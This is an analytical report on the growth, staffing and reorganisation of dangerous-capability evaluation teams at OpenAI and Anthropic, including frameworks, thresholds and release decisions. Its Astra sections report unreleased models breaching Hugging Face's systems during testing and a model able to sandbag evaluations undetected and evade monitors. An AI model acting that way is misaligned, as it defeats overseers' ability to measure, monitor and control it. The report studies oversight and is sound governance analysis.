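# In-House Evaluation and Preparedness Teams at Frontier AI Developers: How They Grew and Who Staffed Them

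## How company safety policies created evaluation jobs

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023 several frontier developers began promising to run dangerous capability evaluations before releasing new models. These evaluations test for abilities such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. The promises did not specify who would do the testing or what background they would have.

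A developer usually sets out its promises in a frontier safety framework, a public policy that lists the capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework. Both contain capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Safeguards limit the harm a capable model can do. They include training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

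Evaluation staff are the employees whose main job is to design, run or report these evaluations. They are easy to overcount because companies also use the word "safety" for much other work. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, distinguishes the preparedness team, which identifies, forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, from alignment researchers, who try to make models follow human intent, and from platform safety teams, which write usage policies and act against misuse. Of these groups, only the preparedness team does work that fits the definition of evaluation staff.

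### From a named harm to a release decision

Evaluation work begins when a company names a harm to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy.

Before a company can test whether a model would help someone build biological weapons, it needs threat modeling, which means working out who would attempt it, what they would lack, and where a model could supply it. Anthropic tried this for biology in the first half of 2023 with specialists who had decades of experience. They defined which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurately and how often a model would have to provide it. Anthropic explained in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information in sequence.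 A single alarming answer therefore proves little. Threat modeling requires subject knowledge that training in machine learning does not provide. When OpenAI later advertised for a threat modeler, it wanted deep experience in threat modeling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, for example from security or national security work, as well as knowledge of how evaluations work, according to a copy of the advert in Teal's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*.

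The simplest kind of test is a multiple-choice quiz. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its policy, allowed staff to skip more demanding tests unless a model did well on a simple one. The most demanding kind is the uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with a model than without. OpenAI's framework outlines one in which trained biologists work with either a search engine and a GPT model or the search engine alone, and a second version with undergraduates. Whoever runs such a study has to recruit participants, set up a control group and do the statistics. Tests of hacking or autonomy instead need software engineers to build a sealed computer environment for the model to act in.

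The test is hard to run because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A model may fail a biology test because it declines to answer, and a careless tester would mistake the refusal for ignorance. Anthropic therefore promised to test with close to its best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI promised to include versions that its staff had trained further for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. The people who know these techniques best are often those whose job is to make models more useful, so a company might look for evaluators among them.

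Both companies also promised to repeat the tests, which did much to turn a project into a permanent job. Anthropic committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. OpenAI committed to testing after every doubling of effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive said available computation was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, a doubling would take four months and a fourfold increase eight months, so Anthropic's three-month deadline would arrive first and its staff would face at least four rounds of evaluation a year. Better training methods also raise effective compute, which would shorten both intervals.

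Anthropic also gave its testers a deadline of sorts. It designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, and allowed at most a fourfold increase between tests. In the worst case, that leaves a further 1.5-fold increase in which to finish the evaluation while training continues. If the testers are too few or too slow, the company has to pause training or use up its margin.

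Someone then has to judge the result. Anthropic set the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, at a 50% success rate across a list of tasks. Its threshold for biology was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, with no number attached, so judging it again takes subject experts. If a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, staff must also find out whether the test was too cautious.

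The last steps are writing and advising. OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for a monthly report to company leaders and the board. Developers also publish a report of a new model's test results and safeguards, called a system card or model card, with the model. The evaluators do not decide on release. At OpenAI, they report to an internal advisory group, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

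Few people can do all of this, so companies have divided it up. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) advertised one set of jobs for engineers who build and run the tests and another for researchers who do the threat modeling in biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy. The engineering job was called "RSP Evaluations", after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

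### The promises of 2023

Before these policies, companies tested for danger mainly through occasional red teaming, in which people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find out what harm it could do. Anthropic had used crowdworkers for this, and OpenAI brought in outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's biology project used a little more than 150 hours of biosecurity experts' time over six months. That is less than a tenth of one full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time for a year, or about 2,000 hours. Anthropic advised others to plan on 100 hours or more for each subject, counting both subject experts and AI experts. At 100 hours each, repeating the exercise in three subjects four times a year would take 1,200 hours, or a little more than half an FTE, so testing models by hand could not have filled a department. The larger task,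 which Anthropic described next, was to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests and build the tools to run them repeatedly.

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the US government. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases within its scope, with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish reports that include their safety evaluations.

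At first the promise applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company behind the leaders might have had nothing to test. When eight more companies joined in September, the government changed the scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, which gave every signatory a reason to have testers.

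The commitments do not specify how many testers the companies should have. The companies promised a "specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that would draw on "independent domain experts", which implies that people would do this work but does not require anyone to hire them. The only staff the text names are "trust and safety teams", which handle product abuse, and the companies promised only to empower them. The commitments also did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

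Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 eventual signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed red teaming in every risk area on the list. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required evidence that a company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Other companies may have had the staff but published nothing about them.

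At the same time, ARC Evals, an evaluation group later renamed METR, was advising several parties on a more demanding idea, which it called responsible scaling policies. It credited much of the concept to the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under which conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. The group thought a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation procedures, a planned response that could include a pause, and accountability. It did not think voluntary policies would be enough, and it warned that nobody yet knew how to build tests that catch real danger without constant false alarms. It also expected the people who carried out these policies to become valuable to regulators as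 "people to hire".

*RSPs are pauses done right*, another essay of the time, uses the term "evaluation-gated scaling" for the part of scaling policies that is important for staffing. A company that has promised to test before it trains a larger model needs testers to keep that promise. A shortage of testers could delay a product under a scaling policy, whereas under the White House commitments it would have meant a less detailed report.

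Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed on December 18. Both policies called for people to carry them out, but neither gave a headcount or a budget. Anthropic created a role for a "designated member of staff" to make sure the company kept its commitments. It also expected to need many dozens of hours of red teaming per topic from world-class experts before it released a more dangerous class of model. OpenAI promised a "dedicated team" and said it would use "domain-specific talent" to develop the tests.

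Amodei was more direct about jobs in his November remarks. He advised other companies to turn the policy into product and research requirements, so that missing a safety deadline would affect their ability to train models and ship products on time. He said several teams at Anthropic "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready, naming security, trust and safety, red teaming and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Only red teaming is evaluation work, so the remark is better evidence of a link between the policy and safety hiring in general than of how many evaluators were added.

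### Three sources of labor

A company that needs evaluators can move people from its safety teams or its capabilities teams (which mainly work to make models more able or useful), or hire new staff. It can also pay outside people or firms (contracted evaluators) to test its models.

Where a company finds its evaluators matters because the supply of safety researchers is limited. If an alignment researcher switches to running biology tests, the company gains an evaluator but loses an alignment researcher, so its total safety effort does not grow. Someone who moves from a capabilities team does add to the total, and also knows how to get the most out of a model. Hiring a biologist or a security engineer from another industry adds to the total too. Hiring from a rival's safety team, or from a nonprofit such as METR, adds to the company's total but perhaps not to the world's.

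Head counts before and after a safety policy can't show whether it led to new hiring, because companies replace people who transfer. If OpenAI moves an alignment researcher into an evaluation job and then fills the old post from outside, the transfer has led to a new hire. Researchers would need to know both who took the new job and what happened to the old one, and companies rarely publish either.

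The earliest evidence points to a mixture of existing and new teams. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary of OpenAI's framework, said the company was reorganizing existing teams and creating new ones. Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, spoke that December of "a new team I'm building". According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the person who led the company's early red teaming of national security risks was a technical employee who had previously worked for the UK government and was then starting a new research team. One leader's background does not show where the rest of a team came from.

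### Would the teams have grown anyway?

A rival explanation for this hiring is that companies had their own reasons to learn what their models could do. A disaster would drive away customers and invite lawsuits. Government agencies may ask for test results before they buy. Security staff need to know what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. On this view, the teams would have grown without any framework, and the frameworks mostly describe what companies already wanted to do.

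Some early evidence suggests that evaluation work preceded the companies' safety policies. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reports that most of the signatories already ran internal red-teaming exercises when they made their commitments at the White House. Anthropic had argued for including red teaming in the commitments, so its existing practice helped to produce them. It also advertised a job on its Frontier Red Team on July 26, eight weeks before it published its policy (Menlo Ventures, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, 2023).

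That last date is weaker evidence than it looks. Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months. If those were the months before publication, drafting began around mid-June, and Anthropic was already writing its policy when it advertised the job. The advert also appeared five days after the White House announcement.

Later adverts are ambiguous in another way. OpenAI's 2026 advert for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* calls reducing frontier risks "paramount to OpenAI's ability to continue deploying models safely". This could equally reflect a commercial motive or the company's framework, which forbids OpenAI from releasing a model above a certain level of risk. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House commitments, because public information did not show whether companies had done anything they would not have done anyway.

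Better evidence would have to come from comparing companies and tracking their hiring over time. If safety policies create the jobs, hiring should rise when a company starts to draft or adopt one, and companies that adopted one late should have had fewer evaluators until then than early adopters with similar products and customers. The tests should also match the policy's categories and timetable. If customers and commercial risk drive the hiring, it should instead follow revenue and government contracts, and testers should spend much of their time on harms that no policy lists. Job adverts can help establish the timing, but they only show whom a company wanted to hire.

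Anthropic's loosening of its policy in 2026, reported in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, offers another comparison. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes risk reports and outside review central. If the old testing timetable kept evaluators employed, some of them should since have moved to writing those reports, or left. An advert from the same year, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, suggests a motive that neither explanation covers well. It places the team inside Anthropic's Policy organization and gives it the goal of making "the entire world safer", with self-improving and highly autonomous systems as the focus for 2026. A company could want a research program like this even if no policy required it and no customer asked for it.

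## OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 and asked it to develop and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which OpenAI published two months later as the Preparedness Framework. The team's other tasks were to carry out the policy, assess what new models could do, run evaluations and internal red teaming, and forecast how catastrophic risks would develop.

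Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed it between two existing teams. Safety Systems tried to stop people from misusing OpenAI's products, and Superalignment worked on the danger of AI systems harming people on their own. Preparedness would study how the harm bad actors could do with AI changed over time, and how to contain it. Its work overlapped with that of Safety Systems from the start, since both teams dealt with misuse, and it differed mainly in its emphasis on measurement and forecasting. Madry wanted his staff to be especially sure of their evidence when they reported that a risk was not yet real.

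In the same talk, Mądry named two early hires, Todor and Kevin, and said he needed more people, but gave no target. That week he also described the team's work to the US Senate in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), presenting it as one way to meet the voluntary commitments of July 2023, again without staff numbers. When the team launched, the news site DIGIT found two open roles, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. These roles fit threat modeling and test building respectively, so OpenAI seems to have planned for both from the start.

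OpenAI also recruited through a contest. It offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of up to ten people with the best ideas about catastrophic misuse, and planned to look for job candidates among the top entrants. Hundreds of people entered, and according to OpenAI, roughly 70% of them emphasized that its models could make malicious actors more persuasive. When OpenAI described the winners, it did not mention whether it had hired any of them.

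### The team's duties under the first framework

The framework that OpenAI (2023) published in December turned these tasks into a routine built around a scorecard. For each of four risks, the team rated a model as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. The rating without safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI had to secure the model. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. The team also had to look for dangers outside the four categories and make the case for adding them.

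When evaluators wanted to change a rating or the framework, they sent their case to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company. Its chair passed the case to OpenAI's leaders with suggested next steps. The leaders appointed the chair and the members, who served for a year at a time. Leaders could also act without consulting the group, which had no power to "filibuster". If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for an urgent review.

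The monthly report was probably the team's best protection. It also went to the board, so evaluators with bad news did not have to rely on a manager to pass it on. But this protection was weaker than it looks, because the leaders or the group's chair could change how often the report appeared.

The team also managed safety drills, which the advisory group was supposed to call at least once a year. The drills would let staff rehearse responding to a fast-moving emergency, including how to withstand pressure from the business or the company's culture.

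An audience member at Madry's talk objected that an advisory group made up of OpenAI employees would have selection bias. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger and said outside red teamers and auditors would provide other views. Two years later, OpenAI planned to create the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory body of experienced cyber defenders, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The council would bring in outsiders on cybersecurity, but the Safety Advisory Group remained internal.

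### What version 2 changed

OpenAI replaced the framework on April 15, 2025. The table compares the first version with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Preparedness team | "Our team", with no name given |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
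| When | Before, during and after training, including after every doubling of effective compute | Before each covered release, and at selected points in development if OpenAI foresees a severe risk |
| What the testers write | A scorecard and a monthly report to the advisory group, leaders and board | A Capabilities Report to the advisory group for each covered model |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
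| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee provides oversight |
| Emergency practice | Safety drills at least once a year | Continuous red teaming, with drills "deprioritized" |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scorecard tests | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |

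The new version changed the mix of evaluators' work by dividing tests into automated "scalable evaluations", which every covered model had to take, and "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red teaming by human experts, which the advisory group could request. OpenAI said it made the change because it was releasing better models more often. Automated tests take engineers time to build, but the same people can then run them on many models.

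Version 2 also created more work on safeguards. Under the first version, staff would run the same capability tests on a model before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI now considered this method flawed, because a low score with safeguards in place is poor evidence that they would withstand a determined attacker. Version 2 requires a separate Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a harm could happen, matches each to the safeguards against it, and gives evidence that they work. Writing such a report requires people who can attack the safeguards as well as people who can measure the model's capabilities.

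Critics concentrated on the release rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even "critical risk" ones if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rules also let safeguards bring a high rating down to medium. As for the second, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after a rival's release only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that it is a weak commitment because the safeguards sections do not specify how much assurance OpenAI needs. Evaluators have more trouble defending an unwelcome finding if the company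 has not set a standard in advance.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, even though most contest entrants had worried about it. The company decided that persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It moved persuasion to its usage rules and misuse monitoring, which other staff handle.

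In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The new framework includes harmful manipulation among its risks, though OpenAI expects to deal with much of that risk by monitoring models after release. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

The most important change for the Preparedness team was that Version 2 no longer mentions it. Version 2 assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the "safety organization leader", and it does not require a monthly report to the board. OpenAI could therefore disband or reorganize the team without violating its own framework. The 2026 governance document mentions a Head of Preparedness, but only as one of several people who may propose changes to it.

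### Changes of leadership

The Preparedness team had three heads in its first 28 months. In 2024 OpenAI moved Madry, the first, to other work, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. By December 2025 the company was looking for a new head and advertised the job at up to $555,000 a year. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic, started in February 2026.

The salary suggests that OpenAI took the vacancy seriously, but it doesn't show the team's size or authority. The turnover may matter more, because forecasting depends on someone following the same risks for years, and a new head needs time to gain enough standing to tell the chief executive that a launch should be delayed.

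### The 2026 reorganization

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) includes the preparedness evaluations in Heidecke's past work. If that is correct, Preparedness already had close ties to the wider safety organization, and the July change moved that whole organization closer to research.

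In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. As of August 18 the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

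The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In both, senior people are responsible for three separate subjects, which are also the three main risks in version 2 of the framework. The Next Web treats the assignment of biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams as undisputed. Scandinaro remained at OpenAI but moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree over whether the people doing this work still form a team. To settle this, OpenAI would have to disclose whether these people share a manager below Jain and have their own budget, and who combines their findings into one judgment about a model.

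The motive is also unclear. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and The Next Web both connected the change to streamlining, which The Next Web linked to OpenAI's plans to go public. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment until he left in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". OpenAI had by then also dissolved Superalignment and a team called AGI Readiness. Those earlier cases are weak evidence about what happened to the evaluators in July, because OpenAI may have kept all of the evaluators' work and changed only who managed it.

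### Should evaluators have their own team?

A separate team makes it easier to report an unwelcome result. If an evaluator's manager is also responsible for a launch date, both have a reason to interpret a borderline score generously. A separate manager, with a budget that does not depend on the launch, reduces that pressure. With a separate team, outsiders also know whom to question afterward.

Version 2 of the framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead working separately could each find such a model acceptable and miss the combined risk.

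The case for placing evaluators among engineers rests partly on the weaknesses of separate teams. The Next Web points out that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team instead of acting on them, and that the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Evaluators who sit with the engineers can hear about a new training method earlier, learn how to get the model to perform at its best, and ask for a fix while it is still easy to make. This advantage grows as models become more dangerous, because once a model has crossed a threshold, most of the remaining work is on safeguards, which the evaluators cannot build without the engineers.

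However, a biologist can work beside the training team every day and still report to a head of safety who isn't responsible for a launch. OpenAI's description of its new structure resembles this arrangement, at least up to Jain. If the July memo still applies, Glaese is above Jain and has to weigh safety against the pace of research. The evaluators' independence then depends partly on whether their findings can reach the advisory group and the board without Glaese's approval, and version 2 guarantees a report only to the advisory group.

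#### The Astra slowdown

In early August 2026, within about two weeks of the reported breakup, evaluations of Astra, a model still in development, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

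OpenAI had already slowed other work over a separate problem, which it disclosed in July: during testing, unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on August 28 and declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just under four weeks after the first warning.

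The tests required specialists. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still had people who could design a difficult evaluation in a few weeks, interpret it and get the company to act on it.

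For supporters of embedded evaluators, this is a good result. OpenAI turned the finding into a company decision overnight and made real sacrifices. Its new monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

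But the episode is a poor test of the new structure. The threshold and the duty to act on it came from a framework that began with the separate team. The reorganization was only days old, so many of the methods and habits behind the decision must have predated it. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after the July breach, which made caution easier to justify inside the company. The company told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has not said who recommended the slowdown, so the recommendation could have come from the subject leads, the advisory group, the security staff or the chief executive.

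The episode also does not reflect well on the period when Preparedness was clearly a separate team. In April 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It was still working out those safeguards when the warning came. OpenAI paused part of the work on Astra, continued the rest under new controls, and did not announce a rewrite of the framework until August 18. It still used the April 2025 definition of Critical when it cleared Astra for release in September.

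OpenAI had also underestimated the abilities of the model behind the July breach and so had not been monitoring it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had created Preparedness to predict such abilities. A separate team existed for nearly three years and did not prevent either failure, although the changes of leadership may have weakened it.

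A later decision is better evidence that tests can still stop a launch under the new structure. OpenAI shelved the launch of another Astra model around the beginning of October after it failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This was two months after the reorganization, and attention to the July breach had had time to fade. It is still unclear whether dangerous capability evaluators ran the tests the model failed.

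That distinction matters because the tests that can delay a model now go beyond dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, added for Astra, that a model must pass before employees may use it. The same document reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. A capability score is less informative if a model can hide what it is able to do, so capability evaluators need help from alignment researchers, whichever team they belong to.

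#### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in early October. He described his former colleagues as smart and hardworking, but thought the company was moving from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster.

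The need for backup layers supports having a separate team, since a second check adds little if the same people do both. But Robinson complained mainly about pace. A separate team working to the same launch schedule would have no more time to test, and an embedded team could do careful work if the company gave it longer. He also ran transparency work rather than evaluations, so his essay is better evidence about the company's general approach than about the new arrangement for evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

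#### The October firings

The firing of three safety researchers raises the question of whether employees under either design can disagree with the company and keep their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three had written to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about their dismissals. They feared that the company's communications about the matter had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

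Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July breach. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the researchers had shared, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

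If the researchers are right, moving evaluators into a separate team would not have protected them, because the same company could still fire them. Their experience would support rules that protect staff who bring in outsiders or take a concern to the board. If OpenAI is right, the case is about confidentiality and has little to do with team structure. Even then, staff who are unsure what they can disclose may tell outside testers less than they should. ABC News does not say that any of the three worked in Preparedness, so the firings are not evidence that OpenAI removed its capability evaluators.

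#### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On November 16, OpenAI announced a first group of assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site workspace and protocols on disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors can be close to the engineers without depending on OpenAI for their jobs, although the company still controls their access.

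Two days later OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. *Managing frontier AI risk* covers isolating models during research, testing alignment before internal use, and guarding against misuse after release. Like the rewrite OpenAI promised in August, it extends protection across a model's whole life. The outside assessors similarly focus on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their announced subjects do not include testing for dangerous capabilities, the work OpenAI created Preparedness to do.

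## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, dates from 2022, according to *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). The company had no policy requiring such tests until its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The team looks for ways people could misuse the company's most advanced models in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous operation, with an emphasis on national security. An ordinary security red team looks for holes in its own company's defenses, but Logan Graham, who helped found the Frontier Red Team and leads it, said its job is to protect society from the company's own models, partly by predicting what they will be able to do a year later.

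### A team older than its policy

Anthropic likely created the team in 2022 because its founders, who came from OpenAI, already believed that unchecked models could cause a catastrophe and wanted to know how close the danger was. It was not keeping a published promise, since no AI company had yet published a frontier safety framework and the White House commitments were still months away. The founding date is firmer evidence of Anthropic's motive than the July 2023 job advert.

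The early team was probably small, judging by its modest biology project in early 2023. By that summer, Anthropic said it was "now scaling up this work" and wanted more independent groups to do the same. The expansion began before the policy was published, but perhaps after Anthropic had started drafting it.

Until September 2023, the team could choose what to test and when, and a late result would have delayed a research post. The policy then set a timetable, under which a late result could hold up training. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes a year of work across four model releases. If each release needed tests in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, the team of about twelve people had twelve rounds of testing to do that year.

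So the policy did not create the team, but it probably made the team's testing more regular and gave Anthropic a reason to add people. It is harder to tell how many people it added, because the earliest published count of the team dates from 15 months after the policy and there is none from before September 2023 to compare it with.

### How a test result becomes a safety level

The policy uses test results to assign each model an AI Safety Level, which sets out the protections it needs. A model belongs at Level 3 if it gives people significantly more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a search engine or other non-AI source would, or if it begins to act on goals by itself. Level 3 requires stronger security for the model's weights and safeguards that block questions about building such weapons.

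The Frontier Red Team supplies much of the evidence for these decisions. Goldman reported that the team runs thousands of tests in high-risk areas and the results can determine when Anthropic tightens its controls. Other companies have adopted the same basic design. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with frontier safety policies, and every policy METR had examined by August 2024 used capability thresholds.

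Even the most demanding tests, such as trials with human participants, can be inconclusive. Anthropic had to decide how to handle inconclusive results twice in the first half of 2025.

#### The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received results from a controlled trial indicating that a version of Claude close to release could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the data at their hotel but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held back the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for ten days.

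The story comes from a TIME investigation, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarized. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes how he and Billy Perrigo reported the cover story on Anthropic in early 2026. Booth spent three days at the company's headquarters and interviewed nearly a dozen executives and researchers, so the account of the delay probably depends on what people at Anthropic, including Graham, remembered about a year later.

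The trial results arrived so close to the launch that staff had to analyze them in a hotel room. Five people were in the room, nearly half of a team that had numbered 11 two months earlier. The ten-day delay probably gave the team time to reanalyze its data but not to repeat the experiment, because recruiting participants for a new trial usually takes longer than that.

The delay is good evidence that a worrying result could postpone a launch, but weaker evidence that the team could have prevented one, because Anthropic still released the model without Level 3 safeguards. In March the team reported that current models fell short of the thresholds for substantially higher national security risk, but warned that the models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in parts of biology.

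#### Claude Opus 4 and Level 3

Three months later, on May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3, its first model with that status. This time it applied the safeguards without first establishing that the model needed them, and called the step "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that its tests had ruled out a need for Level 4, but did not say what had triggered the move to Level 3. Goldman later attributed the decision to the Frontier Red Team's assessments.

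Anthropic could do this because it had developed and tested the Level 3 protections before it needed them. When a model's risks are uncertain, a company with such protections ready can add them and launch on time, instead of delaying the model or releasing it with weaker protections. This takes some pressure off the evaluators.

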